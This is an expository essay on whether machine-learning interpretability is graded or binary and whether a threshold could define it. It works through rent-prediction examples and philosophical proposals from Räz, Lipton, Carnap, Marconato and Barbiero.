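# Is interpretability a matter of degree, and can a threshold define it?

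## What does it mean to define interpretability by conditions, by degree or by a threshold?

In machine learning, interpretability is the extent to which people can understand a model. Programmers of traditional software write the rules that determine its output, but in machine learning they write only a procedure by which the computer learns the rules from examples. Some of the resulting models are short enough to write on an index card. Others, especially deep neural networks, have so many interacting parts that even computer scientists often do not understand why the models succeed or what exactly they have learned (Beisbart and Räz, *Philosophy of science at sea*, 2022).

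Researchers call some models more interpretable than others, but they also call a model simply "interpretable". This yes-or-no description is useful, for example, to a hospital that allows only interpretable models and has to know which ones qualify. How the two descriptions are related, and whether a threshold on the degree of interpretability could define the yes-or-no property, are philosophical questions with some technical parts.

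### Two small models

Suppose a landlord wants to predict the monthly rent of an apartment from its floor area in square meters, its distance from the city center in kilometers and the age of the building in years. A linear formula could do the job:

rent = 400 + 12 × area − 30 × distance − 2 × age

For an apartment of 50 square meters, four kilometers out, in a 20-year-old building, the formula gives 400 + 600 − 120 − 40 = 840.

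A decision tree could also make the prediction. It is a chart of yes-or-no checks with a prediction, called a leaf, at the end of each branch. One such tree has four leaves. If the area is at most 60 square meters, the landlord checks the distance and predicts 900 for up to five kilometers and 750 beyond that. If the area is larger, the landlord checks the building's age and predicts 1,400 for up to 30 years and 1,150 for older buildings. The tree predicts 900 for the 50-square-meter apartment.

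Almost anyone would call both of these models interpretable, but it is harder to say which is *more* interpretable. With the formula, an extra square meter adds 12 to the rent of any apartment, so a landlord only has to learn that once. With the tree, a landlord can't work out how it treats large apartments from how it treats small ones. But the tree needs no arithmetic, so sensible people could rank either model first.

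If the tree grows from four leaves to four thousand, at some point it stops being interpretable, though no single leaf seems to make the difference. The philosopher Tim Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, concludes from such trees that anyone who treats interpretability as a yes-or-no matter has to say how small a "small" tree is. Treating it as a matter of degree avoids this, since one can simply say that interpretability falls as the tree grows.

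### What there is to understand

Both rent models were made by supervised learning, the main form of machine learning. It starts from a dataset of examples that each pair inputs *x* (area, distance, age) with a known output *y* (the actual rent). A learning algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters until its outputs come close to the known ones. The formula's parameters are the numbers 400, 12, −30 and −2, and the tree's are the points where its branches split and the values at its leaves. The makers check the result on examples held back from training. A trained model is the model after training, when its parameters stay fixed.

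A trained model computes a mapping from inputs to outputs, the predictor function *f*. The rent formula simply *is* its predictor function, written out. The tree's function takes a little more notation:

f(x) = c₁·I(x ∈ R₁) + c₂·I(x ∈ R₂) + c₃·I(x ∈ R₃) + c₄·I(x ∈ R₄)

Here R₁ to R₄ are the four groups the tree sorts apartments into, c₁ to c₄ are the rents it assigns to those groups, and I is 1 if the apartment is in the group and 0 otherwise.

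Räz restricts the inquiry to this function, that is, to what a trained model does across all its inputs. He considers how training produced the model, how it works inside and why it gave a particular answer only where they help explain what it does. He calls this functional interpretability, and he chooses this modest target for two reasons. Knowing what a model does is arguably necessary for understanding it, though not sufficient. It also matters to the most people, since nobody can challenge a prediction without knowing what the prediction is.

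The restriction also separates understanding *of* a model from understanding *with* a model. The landlord can understand the rent formula completely and still learn nothing true about the housing market, because the formula may fit the market badly, for example if old buildings in that city are the fashionable ones. Conversely, as Beisbart and Räz report, the philosopher Emily Sullivan has argued that scientists can learn about melanoma from a neural network they only partly understand, as long as they have good grounds for linking the network to the disease. Räz and Beisbart have disputed this elsewhere. The definitions discussed here concern understanding *of* the model.

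### Definitions that differ in form

Definitions of interpretability differ in both form and content. Beisbart and Räz describe it, "very roughly", as the degree to which people understand machine-learning algorithms or have insight into them, which allows for more and less interpretability. They also quote a 2017 survey by Biran and Cotton, which calls a system interpretable if a human can understand its operations, either through introspection or through a produced explanation. A system either meets that condition or fails it. Murdoch and colleagues, whom they also cite, require that people be able to extract relevant knowledge from the model about relationships in the data or relationships the model has learned.

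Many writers switch between these kinds of definition. Zachary Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) starts with a condition: in the strictest sense, a model is transparent if a person can contemplate all of it at once. Lipton adds that a person should be able to take the inputs and the parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. The rent formula passes this test in under a minute. But "reasonable" sets no exact limit, and Lipton's next sentence turns to degree, with the common claim that linear models that use few inputs are more interpretable than those that use many. The glossary entry *What is Interpretability?* from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI, moves in the opposite direction. It defines interpretability as "the degree to which humans can understand" how a system reaches its decisions, then describes what "an interpretable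 model" allows its users to do, without saying what degree of understanding makes a model interpretable.

*On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2023) explicitly moves from degrees to categories. It takes a predictor's degree of interpretability, on a given task, to be proportional to a given person's capacity to understand the decision process from the predictor alone. It then calls a predictor with a high degree "interpretable" and one with a really low degree "black-box". This is effectively a threshold definition with two cutoffs, though the paper gives no number for either, and models between the cutoffs get neither name. Where the cutoffs lie hardly matters for that paper's purposes, but it matters a good deal for saying what interpretability is.

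### Conditions and conceptual analysis

Philosophers have traditionally defined things by giving necessary and sufficient conditions. A necessary condition for being a square is one that every square must meet, such as having four sides. A sufficient condition for being male is one that guarantees being male, such as being a bachelor. The ideal definition gives a set of conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient. *The Classical Theory of Concepts*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls this kind of definition a classical analysis, though the more usual name is conceptual analysis. It traces the search for such definitions to Plato's dialogues, where Socrates asks what all pious things have in common and does not accept a list of pious people or acts as an answer.

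Philosophers test an analysis by looking for counterexamples. "A square is a closed plane figure with four sides" is too broad because it includes trapezoids, while "A square is a red four-sided regular figure" is too narrow because it excludes blue squares. A counterexample need only be possible, since an analysis is supposed to be necessarily true. Even the encyclopedia's own model answer fails this test. It defines a square as a four-sided regular plane figure and explains "regular" as having all sides the same length, which would make every rhombus a square.

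The same test works on the proposal that a machine-learning model is interpretable if and only if it is a linear formula. The four-leaf rent tree shows that the proposal is too narrow, and a linear formula with ten thousand inputs suggests that it is also too broad.

An analysis also must not be circular. On stricter versions of the theory, it must settle every possible case and contain no vague terms, and Lipton's "reasonable time" would fail the second of these requirements. Beisbart and Räz similarly complain that definitions requiring a system's operations to be understandable to humans explain little until someone has made clear what understanding is. There may also be no complete list of conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* cites Wittgenstein's insight that many everyday terms pick out families of cases, and applies it to the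 phrase "necessary condition" itself.

Machine-learning researchers also describe input values as "necessary" or "sufficient" for a model's output, which is easy to confuse with the use of these terms in defining interpretability. *A unified framework for evaluating the robustness of machine-learning interpretability* (2026) uses two scores, α and β, to measure how far a set of input values is necessary or sufficient for an output. In the rent tree, an area of at most 60 together with a distance of at most five kilometers is sufficient for the prediction 900. This is a condition for one output of one model, whereas a conceptual analysis of interpretability needs conditions for a model to count as interpretable.

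### Explication

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap proposed a less demanding alternative called explication, which he set out most fully in 1950. Explication replaces an inexact concept with a more exact one that can be used in its place for some stated purpose. *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering* (Brun, 2015) divides the procedure into two steps. The explicator first makes the old concept as clear as possible, for instance by describing cases where it plainly applies and cases where it plainly does not. The explicator then introduces the new concept with explicit rules for its use.

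Carnap judged the result by four criteria:

- **Similarity:** people can use the new concept in place of the old one where it matters, though differences are allowed.
- **Exactness:** the rules for the new concept are more precise than those for the old.
- **Fruitfulness:** the new concept figures in many general laws or theorems.
- **Simplicity:** among candidates that do well on the other criteria, the simpler one wins.

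The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Explication* uses the example of the definition of "planet" that the International Astronomical Union adopted in 2006. A planet must orbit the Sun, have enough mass to pull itself into a nearly round shape, and have cleared the neighborhood of its orbit. Eight of the nine familiar planets qualified, but Pluto did not. Pluto would have been a counterexample to a conceptual analysis of the old word, but in an explication its exclusion was a drawback that the astronomers judged worth accepting.

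Peter Strawson objected that to replace an everyday concept with a scientific one, as explication does, is "to change the subject". According to *Methodology*, a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Carnap, Carnap replied that many philosophical problems arise from the vagueness of ordinary language, so a problem that vanishes under more precise wording was never a real one. Justus (2011), in *Carnap on concept determination*, recommends explication to philosophers who have lost confidence in intuitions about cases, and therefore in traditional analysis.

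A definition of interpretability has to meet a different standard depending on whether it is an analysis, which can be wrong, or an explication, which can only be better or worse for its purpose and can coexist with others. The four criteria for explication are themselves matters of degree, and Brun reports that for Carnap a new concept is adequate if and only if it meets them "to a sufficient degree". Carnap's notion of adequacy therefore already sets a cutoff on a matter of degree, but nobody has put a number on that cutoff.

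### Warm, warmer, 25 degrees

Carnap also distinguished concepts by their form. "Warm" is a classificatory concept, which sorts things into warm and not warm. "Warmer than" is comparative and puts things in order. "Has a temperature of 25 degrees centigrade" is quantitative and assigns a number. He observed that science has in many cases moved from classificatory concepts to comparative ones and then to quantitative ones.

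We can use measurements to compare things and, once we set a threshold, to classify them. If one room is at 25 degrees and another at 19, the first is warmer, and if a room counts as warm from 21 degrees upward, only the first is warm. But if we know only that two rooms are warm, we can't work out which is warmer or by how much.

Interpretability can likewise be expressed as a classification ("interpretable"), a comparison ("more interpretable than") or a quantity ("interpretable to degree 0.7"). *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) compares classes of models by how hard it is, computationally, to answer certain questions about their outputs, such as which inputs suffice for a given verdict. Under standard assumptions of complexity theory, these questions are strictly easier for free binary decision diagrams, a relative of decision trees, than for multilayer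 perceptrons, a basic kind of neural network. This orders the classes but draws no line between interpretable and uninterpretable ones. The paper presents its measure only as a formal notion to set beside what practitioners already believe, not as the right notion of interpretability.

Carnap himself once used a number to define a class. He saw that when scientists say evidence E confirms a hypothesis H, they can mean either that the probability of H given E is greater than some fixed threshold, or that E raises the probability of H above what it was before. If E raises the probability of H from 0.1 to 0.3, it confirms H in the second sense but, with a threshold of 0.9, not in the first. The threshold sense is respectable philosophy of science, but Carnap had the mathematics of probability to supply the number that is compared with the threshold.

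### The threshold definition

The corresponding proposal for interpretability is short. Let D be a function that assigns every model M its degree of interpretability, and let d be a fixed number. Then:

**M is interpretable if and only if D(M) ≥ d.**

Räz describes this route for readers who still want necessary and sufficient conditions. He prefers the graded notion himself and expects conditions to be harder to find than degrees. In principle, though, the formula gives a condition that is both necessary and sufficient, since all interpretable models, and only those, have a degree of at least d.

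Suppose the rent formula has a degree of 0.8 and the rent tree has a degree of 0.7. If d is 0.6, both models are interpretable, and the formula is more interpretable than the tree. If d is 0.75, only the formula is interpretable, although the models and their order are the same as before.

Räz states the proposal's two presuppositions. The first is that "a singular degree of interpretability is available", meaning a single D that covers formulas, trees, neural networks and everything else, and puts any two models in a definite order. If the degree also varies with the person and the task, as *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* claims, then D(M) is incomplete until we specify whose understanding counts and for what task. The second presupposition is that the choice of d can be principled, which requires a reason for setting it at, say, 0.6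 rather than 0.75.

If someone had already found conditions for interpretability by the direct method, we wouldn't need a threshold, so we first check whether anyone has. We then test the two things a threshold definition presupposes, a degree D and a cutoff d. For D, we ask in what respects one model can be more interpretable than another, whether those respects combine into a single measure, and whether experiments on people could supply one instead. For d, we ask what reason there could be to choose one value over its neighbors. Even if we had both D and d, it would remain open whether the resulting definition is a conceptual analysis or an explication.

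## Has anyone found necessary and sufficient conditions for interpretability?

None of five explicit proposals from philosophy and machine learning gives conditions that all and only interpretable models meet. Some weren't meant to. But each contains at least one definite condition, which we can test on the rent formula, the rent tree and some harder cases. Most of the conditions turn out to depend on a word like "relevant", "understandable" or "tractable", which brings back the question of degree.

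### Knowing every relevant element

The oldest of the five comes from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who was writing about computer simulations. He calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if and only if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly those that bear on whether to believe the result. Beisbart and Räz explain that simulations are opaque in this sense because they have more computational steps than anyone could follow in reasonable time. Deep neural networks are opaque for the same reason, both in training and in use.

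If "transparent" means "not opaque", then a model is transparent to a person if and only if that person knows all of its relevant elements. This condition is necessary and sufficient, and it specifies whose knowledge counts.

But "all" is a demanding requirement. Suppose the landlord's rent formula was fitted to 10,000 past rentals by least squares, the textbook method. Before solving for the four parameters, the method takes nine multiplications per rental, or 90,000 in total. At ten seconds each, doing them by hand would take 250 hours. So if the steps of training count, the rent formula is opaque to practically everyone, and so is nearly every other trained model.

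It seems fair to reply that training is irrelevant to a landlord who only wants to know what the formula does, and Räz's functional interpretability sets training aside in much the same way. But then which models count as transparent depends on the word "relevant", and the definition doesn't specify what is relevant for which purpose.

Even without training, knowing every element is not necessary for understanding what a model does. Beisbart and Räz mention Emily Sullivan's example of a program that calculates factorials (the factorial of 5 is 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1). A programmer can write such a program in several ways. Someone who knows that it calculates factorials knows what it does for every input, without knowing which way the programmer chose.

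Being able to calculate a model's output by hand is not sufficient for interpretability either. A neural network that predicts rent using three inputs and four hidden units has 21 parameters. A landlord could use them to work out any rent by hand and still be unable to say whether the network predicts higher rents for older buildings. Humphreys later added a second notion, representational opacity, to describe how networks store what they have learned in a form that is hard to scrutinize explicitly.

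Other philosophical work on opacity looks only for single properties that are sufficient to make a model opaque, without assuming that one condition covers every case. The test is to take a clearly transparent model, such as a small decision tree, add a property, and see whether the model becomes opaque. Size is sufficient by this test, because nobody can follow a million nested checks, but nonlinearity is not, because small decision trees are already nonlinear and people understand them.

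If large size guarantees opacity, then being small enough is a necessary condition for interpretability, but we still need to know how small, which was the original problem with trees. The premise also has a counterexample, at least for functional interpretability. A tree with 4,000 leaves could check floor area in steps of a tenth of a square meter and add 1.20 to the rent at each step. It is as large as the uninterpretable tree described earlier, but anyone who notices the pattern can state its whole behavior in a sentence.

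### Having the right kind of explanation

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) start instead from explanation. In *What is Interpretability?* (which shares its title with the Stanford glossary entry), they argue that neural networks are already explainable, however complex they are. They consider four standard philosophical accounts of explanation. On one of these, the deductive-nomological account, explaining an event means deducing it from at least one law and some observations. If we replace the law with a hundred smaller laws that jointly entail it, the deduction becomes longer and harder to follow, but it is still valid, so it is still an explanation. They conclude that complexity damages understanding but leaves the network explainable.

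Their remedy is interpretation, which means doing something to an explanation with the aim of getting another that is more understandable. For example, the complete list of calculations by which a network classified a tumor is an explanation of the classification. A short rule that approximates those calculations could be an interpretation of that explanation.

This defines an activity, but we need a property of models. The obvious way to get one is to call a model interpretable if and only if someone can turn an explanation of its outputs into a more understandable one. But then a model that is already as clear as possible would not be interpretable. For example, the rent formula's explanation for the 50-square-meter apartment is the short sum we did earlier, and it's hard to see how anyone could make that more understandable.

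The condition is also too broad. If we print out a network's billion weights and label each with its layer, the printout becomes slightly more understandable, so the network meets the condition. Requiring the new explanation to be understandable *enough* would deal with both cases, but that requirement sets a threshold.

Beisbart and Räz have a different complaint, that the distinction between explaining and interpreting is "rather stipulative". Computer scientists work hard to make models explainable, which would be odd if models were explainable without that effort. And people who try to make a model interpretable want to understand it; they don't usually start with an explanation they want to improve. Beisbart and Räz would rather treat "interpretable" and "explainable" as the same thing and explicate both in terms of understanding.

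I think the complaint is right about how the words are commonly used, but it matters less if the proposal is an explication, since explications may depart from common use. Erasmus and colleagues can also point to methods that fit their account well, such as the common technique of fitting a simple model to a complicated one's predictions. But they say their account is consistent with how machine-learning researchers talk, so they can't dismiss the complaint as irrelevant.

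*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) is a second proposal, and a stricter one, about which explanations count. It aims to define mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out the algorithms inside neural networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi write that an explanation is valid in this field if it is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

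A model-level explanation concerns the neural network alone. In a chatbot, the network only assigns probabilities to possible next pieces of text, and other software does the rest, such as picking among them and running searches. An ontic explanation refers to things that exist, rather than fictions that are useful for prediction. A causal-mechanistic explanation goes step by step from cause to effect without gaps, so it must give more than a correlation (ice cream sales rise with the temperature) or a function (the heart is for pumping blood). A falsifiable explanation is one that an observation could show to be wrong.

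Ayonrinde and Jaburi evidently mean these conditions to be both necessary and sufficient, since they also use them to exclude other approaches from the field, although "if" strictly makes the conditions only sufficient. They also admit that one of the four is partly a result of the field's history. Researchers could look for causal mechanisms in whole chatbots, but the field happened to settle on models.

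All of this defines a research practice. A definition of mechanistic interpretability doesn't specify which models are interpretable, just as a definition of "physics" doesn't specify which objects are physical. If we called a model interpretable whenever it has an explanation of this kind, every network would qualify, because we can list every multiplication and addition in any network, in order. Such a list is about the model alone, mentions only real weights and activations, and has no gaps, and anyone can check it against the network. But a person would learn almost nothing from reading it.

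Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe it as the field's strange predicament that researchers know all of a network's arithmetic and still don't understand the network. They want explanations that compress the arithmetic into something people can grasp. They treat the existence of such explanations as a separate conjecture, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. It states that the algorithms networks use to handle new cases are human-understandable. So the four conditions don't include whether people can understand the network, which matters most for our question.

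They also doubt that interpretation is ever all-or-nothing. They quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob, who says there is "only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision", and add that one must choose how to measure precision. A rough account may be enough for steering a model, but a safety guarantee would need a much more precise one.

### Sharing a person's concepts

An explanation doesn't help someone who doesn't know its terms. Suppose a model labels a photo of a red sports car "positive", and a researcher highlights the pixels that mattered most. The pixels don't show whether the model responded to the car, the color or the sportiness. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, therefore ask when a model's internal variables match the concepts of a particular person. The person matters because a doctor may need the concept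 "intraepithelial", which most patients wouldn't understand.

They call the match alignment. Imagine that the person has a set of knobs, one for each of their concepts, and can watch the model's variables while turning them. If turning the "temperature" knob moves one variable in a predictable way, the person can name that variable "temperature". Applied to a person's concepts H, the definition says that each model variable M that is supposed to be interpretable has the form

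Mⱼ = μⱼ(H_π(j), Nⱼ)

Here π(j) picks out the one concept that goes with variable j, μⱼ converts the value of the concept into the value of the variable, and Nⱼ is random noise. There are two conditions:

- As long as the matching concept stays fixed, the variable does not change, whatever happens to the other concepts.
- As the matching concept increases, the variable on average always increases or always decreases.

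A variable that mixes color with shape violates the condition on the other concepts. A variable that depends only on temperature, but takes the values 7, 3 and 9 at 10, 20 and 30 degrees, violates the condition on direction. Researchers often treat disentanglement, the separation of factors, as a mark of interpretability, but the temperature example shows why separation isn't enough. Temperature in either Celsius or Fahrenheit satisfies both conditions.

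The definition explains a known failure. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to represent the shape and size of a small figure in an image, but not its position. They could still use the "shape" and "size" variables to guess, better than chance, which corner the figure was near. Information about position had leaked into variables named for other properties. Marconato and colleagues prove that aligned variables can't leak in this way.

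This is the most careful of the five proposals as a condition on concepts, but Marconato and colleagues conclude that it is neither necessary nor sufficient for interpretability.

Alignment isn't sufficient for interpretability because a person can misread an explanation whose concepts are perfectly aligned, through inattention, confusion or too much information. A more basic reason is that alignment concerns a model's concepts, not what the model does with them. For example, a decision tree with four thousand irregular leaves might use only floor area, distance and age, which any landlord understands. Its concepts could hardly be better aligned, but the tree would be too complicated to follow. This is no objection to how Marconato and colleagues use alignment, since they have in mind models whose final step is simple, but it does rule out alignment as a complete definition.

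Alignment isn't strictly necessary, because people communicate without perfect agreement on what words mean. It also doesn't need to hold for every concept. If a model sorts apples into ripe and unripe, a person may need to agree with it about "red" but not about "blue", which never comes up. They write that the maximum tolerable misalignment then becomes a variable that depends on the application. This replaces the strict condition with a degree of alignment and a cutoff.

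The same thing happens when they extend the definition to groups of concepts, such as the two coordinates of an object's position, which a model may combine in other ways without confusing anyone. For these groups, the conversion has to be "simulatable", meaning the person can work through it mentally. They concede that nobody can tell in advance which conversions are simulatable, because that depends on the person's knowledge and mental limits, and they suggest user studies to find out.

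### The Standard Interpretable Model

The most ambitious proposal sets conditions on both the concepts and what the model does with them. In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) want a general theory from which researchers can deduce how to build interpretable models. They named it after the standard model of particle physics and borrow that model's reliance on symmetries, properties that stay the same when something else changes.

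Barbiero and colleagues start by describing a "bounded formal user", a person with a fixed vocabulary, a way of scoring how well each word applies, and limited time. Such a person might judge an object round to degree 0.9 and small to degree 0.3, and so "small and round" to degree 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. A model is interpretable for this person if it satisfies three premises, which they illustrate with apples.

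**Concept alignment** requires the model's score for a concept to move in the same direction as the person's. If the person thinks an object is round, the model must also represent it as round. The scores don't have to be equal, since their units are arbitrary. If enlarging a picture of an apple raises the person's score for "size", it must also raise the model's.

**Concept-prediction dependency** means that if a model predicts "apple" because the object is small and round, nothing else may affect the prediction. Changing the background or turning the apple upside down must not change the prediction, because the apple's size and roundness stay the same.

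**Hypothesis space alignment** requires the model to combine concepts only in ways that the person can reason about. The rule "small and round" meets this condition, but a rule that joins a thousand such concepts does not, even if each is clear by itself.

Barbiero and colleagues turn each premise into a constraint to make it checkable. The general form is q(z) ≤ 0, where z is the input and q measures how badly the model violates the premise. They write the three specific constraints with "= 0" instead, which is equivalent because none of the three quantities can be negative.

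For concept alignment, q is a penalty that applies when the person's score goes up and the model's doesn't. If enlarging the apple lowers the model's size score from 0.6 to 0.4, and the penalty is the size of the drop, the violation is 0.2.

For concept-prediction dependency, q compares the changes in the input that affect the prediction with the changes that affect the concepts. Suppose "roundness" is the only shared concept, but the model's apple score is roundness plus w times the brightness of the background. If roundness and brightness are separate inputs, the constraint works out as

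q = w² / (1 + w²)

The violation is 0 at w = 0, where the background has no influence. It rises to about 0.01 at w = 0.1 and to 0.5 at w = 1, where the background matters as much as roundness.

For hypothesis space alignment, q depends on which relationships the person can reason about. Suppose the person can reason only about straight-line relationships. If the apple score is a straight-line function of roundness c, then averaging the scores at c + δ and c − δ gives the score at c. If the score is c², the average is c² + δ² instead of c². For very small steps, the test becomes whether the second derivative of the score is zero. A straight line passes this test, but c² fails because its second derivative is 2.

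So the same three quantities give both a yes-or-no property and a degree. A model is interpretable for the person if all three violations are zero. Otherwise, the size of each violation shows how far off the model is in that respect. Zero is a much less arbitrary cutoff than 0.6 or 0.75, so the theory would come with its own threshold if it worked as a definition.

Barbiero and colleagues tested whether three models that handle both images and text could rank handwritten digits by redness. They showed the models pairs of digits in different strengths of red. All three models' rankings differed considerably from the correct order, and two models sometimes changed their answer when the images swapped places. So the models failed concept alignment even on a concept as simple as redness, although comparing each image with a series of sorted examples completely fixed the ranking for one of them.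 The researchers also tested chain-of-thought, the written reasoning that a language model produces along with its answer. On a scale where 0 means that the answer depends only on the reasoning and 1 is the greatest possible violation, the scores were consistently above 0.8.

Steerling-8B, a language model built around some 33,000 labeled concepts, did far better. Its violation fell below 0.1 once the researchers included the roughly 500 most active concepts. They describe its predictions as depending almost entirely on those concepts, so in practice they too accept a small violation rather than requiring zero. They add that even 500 concepts are hard for a person to inspect.

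The rent formula meets the theory's conditions for a landlord who knows what area, distance and age are and can reason about straight lines. Oddly, when Barbiero and colleagues compare families of methods, they say that linear models and decision trees have none of the three symmetries, because these methods merely assume that their inputs are meaningful to people. That concern is fair for a linear formula over thousands of pixels, but not for the rent formula, whose inputs are meaningful. The definition has to apply to individual models, and for those it gives a better answer than the comparison of families does.

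Their own experiments provide a harder case. They trained small language models that use 623 concepts to predict which of 2,000 possible tokens (words or pieces of words) comes next. They count these models as satisfying hypothesis space alignment because the step from concepts to tokens is linear. But that step has about 1.2 million weights, one for each pair of concept and token. Nobody can reason about that many weights, any more than about a rule with a thousand conditions. The straight-line test checks whether each relationship is linear but doesn't limit the number of relationships. Adding a limit would require someone to choose that number.

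I'm also not convinced by how Barbiero and colleagues treat their best-performing model. It makes predictions from concepts and then adds a correction, the residual, which can use any information in the input. In the apple example, the concepts would be roundness and size, and the residual might use texture. They count this model as satisfying concept-prediction dependency. But if a change of texture can change the answer while roundness and size stay the same, the complete model violates that premise as they define it. The model satisfies the premise only with the residual switched off, and then it predicts text much worse. A model that used only concepts had more than ten times the perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, of an ordinary language model, and their model with its residual off was in the same range as the concept-only model. So the experiment does not show a complete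 model that is both fully interpretable by their definition and as good as an opaque one.

These are problems with particular constraints, and better constraints might fix them. The problem with the phrase "ways that the person can reason about" is harder to fix. Barbiero and colleagues say that their method can describe any class of functions by the changes that leave its members the same. That makes the method very flexible, but the mathematics doesn't determine which class is right for a given person. That is most of what we wanted to know, and someone has to supply it from outside the method.

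They acknowledge this by comparing their premises to Euclid's postulates, which can be changed to produce a different but equally consistent theory. They also leave open whether interpretability requires more than their three premises. People choose the premises, but once they are chosen, how interpretable a model is becomes an objective matter. This is what Carnap called an explication, and a fairly exact one, rather than a discovery of conditions that everyone already had in mind.

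### One word for several ideas

Perhaps researchers never shared a single concept of interpretability. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, published in 2016 before most of the five proposals existed, Lipton surveyed what researchers meant by "interpretable" and why they wanted interpretability. He concluded that the word is "not a monolithic concept" but stands for several distinct ideas.

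Three of the ideas are kinds of transparency. Simulatability, the test discussed earlier, means that a person can step through the entire model by hand. Decomposability means that each part of the model, including every input and parameter, has an intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency concerns the learning procedure, for instance whether we can prove that it will settle on a unique solution. Another idea is post-hoc interpretability, which means explaining a model's predictions after the fact without showing how the model works, for example by pointing to similar past cases. Lipton remarks that people have only this last kind, since we explain our decisions to one another but nobody can inspect the procedure in our heads.

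A model can be simulatable without being decomposable, or the other way round. Suppose a rent formula's only input is the square of the distance divided by the logarithm of the building's age. The landlord can work out the rent in a minute, so the formula is simulatable, but the input has no intuitive meaning, so it isn't decomposable. A tree with four thousand checks on area, distance and age is decomposable because every check makes sense, but nobody can take in the whole tree, so it isn't simulatable. Lipton uses the same point against the popular claim that linear models are more interpretable than deep networks. To match a network's accuracy, linear models often need heavily engineered inputs, while networks can work with raw ones that people recognize.

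Much of the disagreement among the five proposals seems to arise because they describe different ideas of interpretability. Humphreys's condition is close to simulatability. Alignment is a strict version of part of decomposability. Interpretation, as Erasmus and colleagues define it, covers a lot of post-hoc explanation. Some of the counterexamples above test a condition suited to one idea on a model that does well or badly on another.

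If Lipton is right that "interpretable" has several senses, we could require a model to meet all of them, but then even the tree with four thousand sensible checks would fail, along with most models that anyone uses. If we accepted any one sense instead, almost everything would pass, because researchers can produce some post-hoc explanation for almost any model. Both definitions state necessary and sufficient conditions, but neither would help the hospital decide which models to allow. The remaining option is to set separate conditions for each sense. Lipton recommends roughly this, arguing that anyone who claims a model is interpretable should first fix a specific definition. The philosopher Maya Krishnan goes further and doubts that we need the concept at all. A threshold definition would have to be split in the same way, with one degree and cutoff for simulatability, another pair for decomposability,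 and none for "interpretable" on its own.

But the evidence that "interpretability" is ambiguous is that researchers use the word in different ways and that a model can do well in one way and badly in another. The same is true of words we don't usually consider ambiguous. A marathon runner and a weightlifter are both fit, one mostly in endurance and the other mostly in strength, and we don't conclude that "fit" has two meanings. Simulatability and decomposability could likewise be dimensions of interpretability as a single graded property.

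## In what respects can one model be more interpretable than another?

Räz looks for the dimensions of interpretability by examining four families of models that researchers already consider at least somewhat interpretable: linear models, regression trees, and the more flexible MARS and GAMs. For each family, he asks what people grasp when they understand the predictor function.

He borrows two tests from the philosophy of science to keep "grasp" from becoming just another word for "understand". First, a person grasps a function to the extent that they can infer how changing an input would change the output. Second, they grasp it to the extent that they can anticipate roughly how it behaves without calculating, for example by picturing its graph. A feeling of understanding isn't enough, because people must be able to teach the grasp to others and check that those others have it.

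### Linear models

A linear model with n inputs has the form

f(x) = β + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where β is a starting value (400 in the landlord's rent formula) and each w is the weight of one input.

Each weight has a plain meaning. For example, an extra kilometer lowers the rent by 30. The model adds the contributions together, so the landlord can think about distance without knowing the area. The function also has a simple shape, a straight line for one input and a flat surface for two. Nobody can draw the graph for three inputs, but Räz finds it implausible that linear models stop being interpretable for that reason.

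Linear models are also the only ones in which the same change in an input always produces the same change in the output, whatever the inputs' values. Suppose the landlord can't see the formula but knows that it is linear. For an apartment of 50 square meters, four kilometers out, in a 20-year-old building, the prediction is 840. One more square meter gives 852, one more kilometer gives 810 and one more year gives 838. From these four predictions, the landlord can work out all three weights and the starting value of 400, and so knows what the formula will predict for any other apartment.

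### Regression trees

The trees in the study are of a standard kind called CART, short for classification and regression trees. Their functions have the same form as the rent tree's, with any number of groups:

f(x) = Σ cᵢ · I(x ∈ Rᵢ)

As before, cᵢ is the prediction for group Rᵢ.

The learning algorithm grows the tree one split at a time. Suppose it has four past rentals, with areas of 40, 50, 70 and 90 square meters and rents of 800, 840, 1,240 and 1,320. It tries every possible split by area and predicts the average rent on each side. A split between 50 and 70 gives averages of 820 and 1,280, and the squared errors add up to 4,000. The other two splits give totals above 100,000, so the algorithm splits between 50 and 70. It then repeats this within each group. When the tree is large enough, it prunes the splits that add too little accuracy for their complexity.

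To understand the resulting function, the landlord has to grasp the partition, which is how the tree divides up all possible apartments. This is easy in the four-leaf rent tree because each group has a short description, such as "larger than 60 square meters and older than 30 years". In a standard textbook that Räz cites, Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman point out that an arbitrary division into boxes could be hard to describe. Repeated splitting avoids this, and people can draw the tree however many inputs there are. They also suggest that trees are popular in medicine because doctors think in a similar way.

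### Two ways to grasp a function

The landlord's method for the linear formula fails badly on the tree. The tree predicts 900 for the same 50-square-meter apartment, and still predicts 900 if the apartment is one square meter larger, one kilometer farther away or one year older. A landlord who relied on these four predictions would conclude that area, distance and age have no effect on rent.

In general, people cannot infer a tree's behavior in one group of apartments from its behavior in another. Räz therefore says that people grasp linear functions from the bottom up, starting with the effect of each input, and trees from the top down, starting with the whole partition and then looking up the value for each group. He concludes that these are two different paradigms of interpretability. There is thus more than one way to achieve even the modest goal of knowing what a model does.

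Both ways rely on the form of a representation, which is an equation in one case and a tree diagram in the other. The landlord could generalize from four predictions only because they already knew that the formula was linear. But this is a similarity in how people write functions down, and it doesn't follow that the functions themselves share a property.

### No shared mathematical property

If all highly interpretable functions had some mathematical property that other functions lacked, we could define interpretability by that property. Räz considers whether such functions have to be linear, smooth, continuous or monotone (never changing direction as an input increases). Small decision trees are highly interpretable, but in general they have none of these properties.

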